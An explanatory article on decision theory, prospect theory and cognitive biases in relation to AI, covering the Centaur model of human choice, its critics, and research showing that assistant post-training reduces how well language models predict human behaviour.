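# Training AI on human cognitive biases or on ideal rationality: gains and risks

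## What people should choose and what they do choose

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement or choice from a stated standard of rationality. Psychologists have documented dozens since the 1970s. A famous one is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a fictional woman named Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second option, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

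Developers can train an AI model to choose as an ideal reasoner would, which is what most users want from a system that checks a proof or prices a contract. They can also train it to predict, copy or allow for the way people actually choose, including such errors. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) lists uses for human-like models, including simulated patients for trainee psychiatrists, forecasts of how a population will respond to a policy, and simulations of how a student learns. A simulated patient who reasoned flawlessly would teach a trainee little. But a model that has learned human errors may repeat them in its own advice, and a model that predicts those errors well gives its operator a way to steer people.

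### Normative and descriptive models

A normative model describes how people should choose, while a descriptive model describes how they do choose, including their errors and variation. Under the simplest normative model for money, a person maximises expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Its expected value is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60, so a person who maximises expected value would not give up the gamble for less than $60, but most people would accept far less.

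Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they present the $60 as what the axioms of rational choice require. Economists usually defend expected utility as the standard, where "utility" means how much a person wants an outcome. A second $100 may matter less to someone than the first, so a cautious person can settle for somewhat under $60 without breaking any axiom. The axioms require preferences to be consistent. For instance, preferences must not run in a circle, and a consequence that two options share must not affect the choice between them.

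According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), expected utility still has wide support as a norm, but few people now think it describes behaviour. The economist Maurice Allais found one of the early counterexamples. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility rules out that combination, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. In a 1974 experiment, 17 of 29 subjects made this pair of choices.

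Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation of expected utility theory, made choices that violated them when Allais put such a problem to him in Paris in 1952. On reflection, Savage decided that he had made a mistake, and he kept the axioms. Allais thought that the choices of sensible people counted against the axioms. Because the two men agreed about what people do but not about whether it was an error, the definition of a cognitive bias has to mention a *stated* standard.

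### Prospect theory and one gamble worked through

Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's descriptive model of choice under risk. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out the two-part version below and fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford.

The value function converts money into subjective value. It starts from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and treats every outcome as a gain or a loss from there:

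v(x) = x^α for a gain of x

v(−x) = −λ × x^α for a loss of x

The median student had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. The exponent α is below 1, so each further dollar counts for a bit less than the one before. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, and a value above 1 means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The experiment also showed loss aversion directly, since the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

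The weighting function converts a probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the weight equals p. The median estimates were lower, at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Values in this range give small probabilities a weight above p and moderate or large ones a weight below it. The median student treated a 5% chance of $100 as worth $14 and a 95% chance as worth only $78. For losses, the same distortion has the opposite effect on caution. A 5% chance of losing $100 felt as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance felt only as bad as a sure loss of $84. In this model, it therefore makes sense for one person to buy both a lottery ticket and insurance.

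For the gamble that Liu and colleagues describe, the median parameters give this:

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Subjective value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | 0.8 | 0.607 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Lose $100 | 0.2 | 0.257 | −129.5 | −33.3 |
| Total | | | | 1.7 |

The last step is to find the sure gain with the same subjective value. Solving x^0.88 = 1.68 (the total before rounding) gives about $1.80, so a person with these parameters would swap a gamble worth $60 on average for roughly $2.

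Loss aversion and probability weighting contribute about equally to lowering the equivalent sure amount. This amount is about $30 with the true probabilities and the same value function, and also about $30 with the distorted probabilities and no loss aversion (λ = 1). With both effects, it falls to $2. The decision weights add up to 0.86 rather than 1, which the theory permits when a gamble mixes gains and losses.

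With several possible gains, the weighting function applies to the chance of doing *at least* this well, and not to each outcome separately. Liu and colleagues vary the gamble so that the person wins $50 with 60% probability and $100 with 20%. On the median parameters, the $100 prize gets a weight of 0.26, above its true probability, and the $50 prize gets about 0.35, far below its own. This is what probability weighting comes to in general: people act as if the chance of extreme outcomes were higher, and of ordinary ones lower, than it is. (Liu and colleagues go on to build this distortion into the objective for training a language model.)

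The direction of the effect is much more reliable than the $2 figure, which is a small difference between two large numbers and so changes a lot when the inputs change a little. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Using 1.955 instead of 2.25 raises the sure amount to nearly $8. Using 2.4 makes the total negative, so the person would pay to avoid the gamble.

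Not everyone is even loss averse. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, ran three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 people in all, and found that about half were loss *tolerant*, meaning they accept gambles that include a loss and lose money on average. In one test, people could accept or refuse an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. In the representative sample, 60% accepted, compared with 28% in a sample of undergraduates. Economists who tried to predict the result were almost exactly right about the students but expected the public to behave the same way. Most earlier estimates came from student or laboratory samples, so I think the 1992 parameters describe graduate students fairly well but randomly chosen adults poorly.

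### When a bias is a sensible shortcut

Expected utility takes no account of the time and effort that thinking requires. Savage himself recognized that a person who has to bet on some remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to obey the theory, even if the prize wasn't worth the effort. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed bounded rationality, a standard suited to agents with limited information and limited computing power. His best-known example of a bounded strategy is satisficing, which means looking through the options only until one is good enough. Chess players don't try to calculate the best move in full, and they shouldn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts, Simon pointed out that such a calculation would cover more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

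Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental shortcut for a given person and situation as the one with the highest expected utility of the result minus the utility lost to the time and attention it uses. Suppose someone faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so they take it without looking at the other five. They may have missed a better gamble, which is a failure by the standard of expected utility. By Lieder and Griffiths's definition, stopping there can still be the right policy, because looking at the others would take more time and attention.

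The same reasoning may explain part of probability weighting. A person with time to consider only a few possible outcomes does well to consider the ones that matter most, which are often the best and the worst. Their choices will then give too much weight to extremes, which produces both the fear of flying and the appeal of lotteries. There is also a dispute about whether the weighting is a mistake. One view is that people misjudge the probabilities, which is supported by the fact that the distortion appears to go away when people learn the odds by sampling outcomes instead of reading a description. The other view is that people know the odds but prefer to act as if they were different, which makes the weighting a matter of taste.

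Resource rationality shows that a biased way of thinking is not always worse, but the idea is easy to overuse. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In their method, researchers revise their assumptions about mental effort when the predictions fail, so a good fit after several revisions is only weak evidence that people are resource-rational.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that language models do not work under the limits of time and resources that make these shortcuts worthwhile for people. A model that copies a shortcut can therefore make the same error without the savings in time and resources.

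### How language models learn from people

A large language model starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next word in very large collections of text. People wrote most of that text, so predicting it well includes predicting their mistakes. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It can be instruction-tuning, where the model learns to follow requests, or reasoning training, where it learns to produce correct answers along with step-by-step working.

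One common method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. Errors that the reward model learned from the human raters therefore pass into the language model.

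To get from choices to scores, the developers need an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality: people usually pick the better option and err at random, and they err more often when the options are close. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

where the parameter β stands for how reliably people pick the better option. If β times the difference in scores equals 1, the person picks the better answer 73% of the time. If it equals 3, the figure is 95%, and if it equals 0 the person is tossing a coin.

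The weak point is the assumption that errors are random. Suppose 73% of raters prefer an answer that commits the conjunction fallacy about Linda. With β set to 1, the formula scores that answer one point higher than the correct one. Hiring more raters does not help, because a larger sample averages out random errors but makes an error that most people share look better established. How to infer what people want when their choices are distorted like this is a separate research problem.

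### Scoring a prediction of human behaviour

Behavioural fit is how well a model predicts what people did. Binz and colleagues measure it by negative log-likelihood, averaged over all choices. Each choice is scored as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose, so lower is better. A choice to which the model assigned 99% scores 0.01, and one to which it assigned 1% scores 4.6.

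Suppose ten people can each choose between the $60 gamble and a sure $30, and seven take the $30. A model that gave each person a 70% chance of taking the sure money scores 0.61, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.69. A model that gave each person a 99% chance of gambling, because gambling maximises expected value, is right about three people and badly wrong about seven. It scores 3.23, far worse than the model that always answers 50%. If it had put the chance at 100%, its score would be infinite.

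The measure also heavily penalises a model that captures the bias but misjudges how much people's answers vary. A model that is 99% certain each person will take the $30 scores 1.39, twice as bad as the coin toss, even though it is correct about the majority.

### Predicting, having, correcting for and exploiting a bias

Predicting a bias means assigning the right probabilities to what people will do. A model can put a 70% chance on people taking the $30 and still take the gamble when an operator asks it to choose on its own account. If it takes the $30 itself, it has the bias, at least in its behaviour. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, make a related distinction between human-level systems, which match or beat human accuracy, and human-like ones, which show similar errors and similar uncertainty. They add that a system can reach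 human-like judgements through internal workings that are nothing like a person's, so a good behavioural fit is evidence only about the system's outputs.

A language model that predicts human errors can end up making them when it is used for decisions. A base model predicts human text, so if someone asks it to choose, it will tend to continue with what a person would have written. If the operator then acts on that continuation, any human error in it becomes part of the system's own decision.

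Correcting for a bias means using knowledge of the error to discount it. Horter and colleagues do this by lowering β for any comparison that a second language model flags as likely to reflect a bias, so that the comparison counts for less when they fit the reward model. This requires deciding which choices are errors, and Savage and Allais disagreed about that. If probability weighting is a preference rather than a mistake, "correcting" for it overrides what the person wants.

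Exploiting a bias means using the same knowledge to get someone to make the choice you want. A trader who can predict that the owner of the $60 gamble values it at $2 can offer $5 for it and gain $55 on average. If the trader closes the deal by dwelling on the possible loss of $100, that is manipulation, which means influencing a choice by exploiting a weakness in judgement instead of giving reasons or true information. An adviser with the same prediction could tell the owner that the gamble pays $60 on average before the trader makes an offer.

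## Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices

Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments, including their mistakes. Marcel Binz of Helmholtz Munich and about forty co-authors released it in 2024 and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Most existing theories of behaviour cover only one kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, describes how people choose between gambles, but not how they learn, plan or explore. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wanted a single model for any experiment that a researcher can describe in words.

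### From an experiment to a transcript

Centaur's training dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. The experiments include gambles, memory tests, category learning, planning problems and "bandit" tasks, where people try to find which of several slot machines pays best. Binz and colleagues chose experiments that had public data on every trial and could be turned into text with little loss of information, and transcribed them by hand.

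Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. It starts with the instructions, worded much like the originals, and then lists what the participant saw, which keys they pressed and the outcomes. Double angle brackets mark the key presses. In a simplified sample from Binz and colleagues, a participant chooses between lottery N, which has an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise gives nothing, and lottery U, which gives 3 points for certain. N has the higher expected value (3.2 points), but the participant presses U. Prospect theory predicts this choice because, with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, N is worth about as much as a sure 2.3 points.

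### Training on the human responses only

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters alone and added small "low-rank adapters" to the layers. If X is the input to a layer and W is the layer's original matrix, the adapted layer computes

Y = XW + α × X L₁ L₂

The matrix L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, L₂ expands these back to full size, and α scales the correction. Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which together add 0.15% to the model's size. One pass through Psych-101 took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting.

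The training loss is computed only on the human responses, not on the instructions. In the lottery example, a model that gives U, the person's choice, a probability of 70% has a loss (negative log-likelihood) of 0.36, while one that gives it 20%, because N pays more on average, has a loss of 1.61. The loss is lowest when the model gives each error a probability equal to how often people make it, so the objective is behavioural fit and doesn't favour the better lottery.

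Fine-tuning did not reduce Centaur's general capabilities, since its scores on standard machine-learning benchmarks held steady. Its behaviour became more like people's on a set of ten behavioural measures.

### Results on new people, tasks and domains

Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment for the first test. They compared Centaur with the unmodified Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most built for particular tasks. Later tests used experiments outside Psych-101. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

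| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The task's structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur assigned an average probability of 64% (geometric mean) to the response the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its lead was consistent but small, with a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.20 against Llama and 0.18 against the cognitive models. Surprisingly, Llama scored within 0.02 of the cognitive models without any training on Psych-101, even though psychologists had designed those models for these tasks.

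The comparison probably favors Centaur somewhat. Researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each participant separately, but here each cognitive model used one set of parameters for all participants. Centaur, however, can pick up a person's habits from the earlier trials in the transcript.

The test with a new cover story used the "two-step task", in which participants choose a spaceship, land on one of two planets and ask an alien for treasure. Some people repeat whatever choice was rewarded last time, while others work out which planet each ship tends to reach. Psych-101 includes the spaceship version, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The test with a changed structure added a third slot machine to a task that has only two in Psych-101. The cognitive model did badly there, scoring 0.98 (lower is better) when random guessing among three options scores 1.10, but it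 was using parameters from the two-machine task.

Centaur also predicted people well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz's group later tested it on held-out tasks from the larger Psych-201 dataset and found an average effect of d = 0.28 in its favour.

In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, an outside group, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), tested Centaur on tasks much further from its training data. They used nine published studies in which programmers read code and, for example, stated its output or rated its readability. Centaur averaged 1.63 and Llama 1.85, where lower is better. Centaur did better in seven studies, about the same in one and slightly worse in another. The overall effect was again small (d = 0.17), but Centaur had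 not been trained on experiments about programming.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's uncertainty tracks response times, since people tend to respond more slowly when their response is less predictable. Across nearly 4 million response times, a regression on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models. The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), reported 58%, 40% and 38%, without the logarithms that the published analysis uses. Centaur predicts response times best in both analyses, but the percentages depend heavily on the method.

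Binz and colleagues also tested how well Centaur's internal activity predicts human brain activity. Using linear regression on scans of 94 people playing the two-step task, they found that Centaur's internal activity gave consistently better predictions of activity in each brain region than Llama's. In a second dataset, with five people reading 1,000 sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013). That test was mainly a check that fine-tuning had not damaged an unrelated ability, so it can't support much more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without fine-tuning on the task can match brain data about as well, so the match is weak evidence that Centaur works as a brain does.

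### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

In nearly all of these tests, Centaur is given the person's real earlier choices. To stand in for a participant, a model has to generate the whole session, with its own choices added to the transcript as it goes. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why doing well at the first task doesn't guarantee doing well at the second. Suppose that one of two slot machines pays more often in the first half of a session and the other pays more often in the second half. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts people quite well, because they mostly do repeat, and it fails mainly on the trial where they switch. But when the rule is used to generate a whole session from its own choices, it hardly ever switches.

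Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own in a few tasks. One was the horizon task, in which people make four forced choices between two slot machines and then either one or six free ones. Trying the less familiar machine is worth more when six free choices remain, and people explore more in that case. Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, its runs showed the same mixture of strategies as the human sample.

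Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task but came to a different conclusion. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it did not show the effect of having more choices left, and its choices did not improve over the session as people's do. Binz and colleagues had compared average earnings and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of good choices trial by trial. A model could match people's averages without matching how their choices change over a session, but this doesn't fully explain the disagreement about exploration.

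In the task where the odds swap halfway, Centaur again predicted better than Llama but adapted less when it played alone. In some runs it stayed with one machine to the end. The comparison here was with a simulated learner, not a group of people. The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which isn't in Psych-101. Participants have to discover a sorting rule that later changes without warning. People sometimes stick to the old rule for too long, and Centaur did this far more often.

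The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported that it recalled more digits than people can and responded with superhuman speed. Psych-101 contains a digit-span task, so the memory result is hard to explain by the experiment being unfamiliar.

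### Uses so far and uses proposed

The best-documented use of Centaur is to improve a theory. Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people choose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts rated them positively or negatively. The experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. From the choice data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the rule that people take the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert. This rule fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit with a penalty for extra parameters. Centaur scored lower, at 72.5, so the rule still left some predictable behaviour unexplained.

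Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, a method called scientific regret minimisation. In one of them, the best and worst experts liked product A, while everyone except the best expert liked product B. The rule picks B by three ratings to two, but the participant chose A. In all the cases, the best expert outweighed a majority. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and favouring the better experts. The new model scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and a person can read it in one line.

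The participant may not have made a mistake. If the experts err independently, then by Bayes' rule B has a 51% chance of being the better product, so following the best expert barely lowers the chance of picking the better product and saves some counting.

The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a predictive model from scratch, so a ready-made one helped. But this is a single case study by Centaur's developers.

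The other uses are mostly proposals. Binz and colleagues suggest trying out experiments on Centaur to find the designs with the largest effects or to estimate how many participants a study needs. The failures that Namazova and colleagues found matter most here, because the model must simulate whole sessions of a pilot study without human choices as input. It must do the same to simulate patients, pupils and responses to policies. Lehmen and colleagues propose using such models to flag code that programmers will find hard to understand.

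### Prediction and explanation

Many cognitive scientists object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, compare it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-running computer models of how the parts of the mind work together. Because those models specify mechanisms, they rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to learn to repeat actions that bring no reward. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could reproduce data showing such patterns, because its method picks up any statistical regularity.

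Binz and colleagues had already tested Centaur on a study of economic games in which participants had to predict either other people's moves or those of an artificial agent with matching statistics. People found the artificial agent hard to predict, and Centaur also did worse on it, with 64% accuracy for the human moves and 35% for the artificial ones. So the finished model doesn't fit everything equally well, but this doesn't answer Orr and colleagues, who object to the method. Fine-tuning Llama on the artificial agent's moves would presumably produce a good predictor of those.

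A related objection is that Centaur isn't doing 160 different experiments. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes its task as the same every time, which is to continue a story about someone in an experiment, while the people in the experiments were remembering letters or pulling levers. In a go/no-go task, for instance, people have to hold back a key press when a certain stimulus appears, and reading a description of that is a different activity. Orr and colleagues add that nobody has given the text versions to human participants. Testing people on the transcripts would at least show how much the change of format matters.

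Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether a model must be trained on human choices to fit human behaviour well. They gave other language models background text on how the two-step task works, but did not fine-tune them on it. These models came close to Centaur's fit, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. This illustrates Ying and colleagues' point that systems can reach human-like judgements through quite different internal workings.

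The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Orr and colleagues note that the *Nature* version makes a weaker claim than the preprint did to have unified the study of cognition, and Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. On the present evidence, Centaur is a model of behaviour in experiments. The product-rating study shows that such a model can help build a theory of cognition, though people had to write the theory.

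### Do the predictions depend on the task?

Human choices contain patterns that have little to do with the task, such as repeating a choice, alternating, or preferring one key. A model could score well by learning these habits from the list of earlier key presses. Xie and Zhu (2025) raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* after they removed crucial task information and found that Centaur still beat the cognitive models.

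Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions in one condition and everything except the key presses in another. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

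Their own results also count against the idea that the instructions make no difference, because Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison. The false instruction is a weaker test than it looks, because the transcript still showed that the participant had not pressed J every time. A careful human reader predicting the next key would also conclude that this person was ignoring the instruction. Centaur was trained to make that kind of prediction, which is a different skill from following instructions.

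The most thorough test so far is by Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained their own smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. Their measure is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survives:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for random guessing. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance. Without the instructions, the average R was 0.84. In a two-option task with an original score of 0.44, the score would rise only to 0.48. Oh and Gobet then cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points". R fell to −0.12, and with the key presses alone it was −0.26. Masking those details accounted for 76%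 of the total loss.

The criticism about instructions holds up, but the broader claim that the models rely on habits does not. The instructions matter little, probably because the trials reveal most of the task. The 76% may be too high, however. A negative R means the model was confidently wrong, since blind guessing would have given zero. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the strange wording of the masked transcripts, which looked like nothing in the training data. Oh and Gobet also worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters, not Centaur itself.

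Lehmen and colleagues did test Centaur, and their results support the same conclusion. When they removed the earlier trials and responses from the programming studies, Llama's performance fell more than Centaur's, and the gap between them grew from d = 0.17 to 0.43. Removing the code or the task description narrowed the gap to 0.13. But Centaur also had an advantage when given no information, most likely because training on Psych-101 had made it predict one-character answers.

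### Smaller models and other training data

Predicting choices in experiments like those in Psych-101 does not require Centaur's 70 billion parameters. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and one with 0.6 billion matched their reproduction of Centaur once they gave it larger adapters. Fine-tuning mattered about ten times as much as model size. This somewhat weakens a criticism by Orr and colleagues, who calculate that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, since the 0.6-billion model has fewer than 60.

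Model size matters much more for new kinds of experiment. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the eight main models' scores differed by up to 0.244, compared with 0.028 on Psych-101, and the larger models did better. Only three of the fourteen models beat a 14-billion-parameter model with no training on human choices. Someone who wants predictions for an unfamiliar experiment may therefore do better with a large general model than with a small specialised one.

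Other successors change the data or the training method, and Oh and Gobet summarise several. Be.FM draws on the literature of behavioural science. Socrates uses large social surveys that include demographic details about each person, which Psych-101 mostly lacks. Its developers found that the model predicted individuals better when trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers than when trained by plain imitation. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to data on risky choices, so that the model reasons in words before it predicts. They found that this reasoning had a causal effect on the accuracy of its predictions. GeCCo skips fine-tuning and has a language model write cognitive theories as computer code. These theories matched or beat both Centaur and the best theories written by hand.

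### Decision models as stand-ins for people

Decision models, a newer class of systems, take a description of a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single step. Companies sell them for jobs such as sorting customer requests. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested ten of them against eight language models as substitutes for people in economics. Unlike Centaur, the decision models had no special training on human choices.

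The language models' main weakness was that their answers varied too little. In a survey about how households would react to a 10% change in earnings, most language models fitted the spread of human answers worse than a model that gives all seven answers equal probability. The four leading decision models fitted it better than every language model. In economic games, these decision models came closer to the human spread in 79 of 80 comparisons, although the language models were better at matching the most common answers.

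The third test used a field experiment in which job applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap grew, people's choices shifted gradually from one job to the other, and so did those of the leading decision models. The language models tended to switch all at once.

These models are also cheap to run. Saxena and colleagues estimate that a simulation with 10,000 agents over 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 with the cheapest leading decision model and $400 to $600 with the larger language models. However, all the human data were public before the developers trained the models, so some results may reflect material the models had already seen.

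Between 25% and 30% of the job applicants seem to have chosen at random because they weren't paying attention. The estimate was below 10% for nearly all the models of both kinds, and close to zero for most. Saxena and colleagues removed inattention from the data before comparing the curves, so the good fit applies only to attentive applicants. They suggest fine-tuning decision models on records of human choices, as Binz and colleagues did with Llama, but have not yet tried it.

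## The same models before and after assistant training

Centaur predicts human behaviour better than the Llama model it was built from because its training rewarded accurate predictions of human choices. Ordinary post-training rewards other things, such as answers that raters like or correct solutions. Researchers test how this affects a model's ability to predict human behaviour by comparing a base model with the assistant that the same developer built from it. Both share the same pretraining, so post-training should account for any difference between them.

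### What post-training costs in behavioural fit

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz and colleagues made this comparison on Psych-201, a dataset with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. It extends Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur. The additions include several studies of children and of different cultures, and new kinds of task, such as deciding whether strings like "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. Researchers who answered a public call contributed the data, along with details such as each participant's age and nationality.

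Binz and colleagues tested three families of open models: Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama 3 from Meta and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. For each experiment, they compared the negative log-likelihood of people's responses under the base model and under its post-trained version. Every type of post-training made the fit worse, with an average effect of d = 0.11 for instruction-tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. The base model fit people's responses better in almost every direct comparison.

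These are small effects, but so was the benefit of training on human choices. Centaur's advantage over Llama on new participants was d = 0.20, so reasoning training loses roughly two thirds as much fit as ten million human choices added. (The two figures come from different datasets, which makes this only a rough guide.)

The loss has grown with each generation of Qwen models. For instruction-tuned models, the average gap was:

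| Generation | Gap between base model and assistant (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The wider gap means that post-training now undoes more of what the base model learned about people. It doesn't by itself mean that the newest assistants predict people worse than the old ones did, because the base models improved over the same period. Binz and colleagues traced only the Qwen family across generations, and other developers may have changed their methods differently.

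Post-training changes which response a model gives the highest probability, as well as how high that probability is. In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' top answers matched people's responses less often than base models' did. Overconfidence may explain part of the assistants' worse log-likelihood, which penalises it heavily, but overconfidence alone would not make their top answers match less often.

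The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result either. Developers train assistants on conversations with special markers around each turn, and Binz and colleagues left these markers out of their main test. When the researchers restored the markers, the assistants did worse.

The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language processing. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text, and that reasoning training overwrites them because it rewards correct answers. This explanation would fit the pattern, but they did not test it, for example by varying the amount of reasoning training.

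Many researchers try to make assistants more human-like by describing a person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues added a short mock interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores where available. The interview made practically no difference to how well that person's responses were predicted (effects between d = −0.02 and d = 0.02), even in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. This is probably because the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices, which reveal more about how they approach the task than their age or nationality does.

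### Games with a history and games without one

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a large exception to this pattern. They compared 120 base models with the assistants trained from them on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether a product is good, and the buyer decides whether to believe the claim. In the negotiation game, two sides haggle over a price, and either can leave for another trading partner. The remaining games are two classic matrix games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, played ten times in a row.

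Shapira and colleagues had the models predict people's decisions rather than play the games themselves. They gave each model the transcript up to the point where the person had to decide, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer, such as "accept" or "reject". They then correlated these probabilities with the real decisions, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

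They ran the same contest on one-shot matrix games, where the players meet only once, and on choices between two lotteries:

| Task | Human data | Base model wins | Assistant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | about 93,000 decisions | 14 | 57 |
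| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, 28 to 31 people each | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in multi-round games, but assistants won by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries.

The advantage of base models in long games held at about 5 to 1 whether both models received plain text or the assistant's chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. The assistants still lost by 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation when the models were told to predict what a human would do. The gap grew with model size. Shapira and colleagues kept only 235 of a possible 480 comparisons. They dropped pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on the valid answers, or in which neither predicted people even moderately well. Base models still won the majority under every other cut-off the researchers tried.

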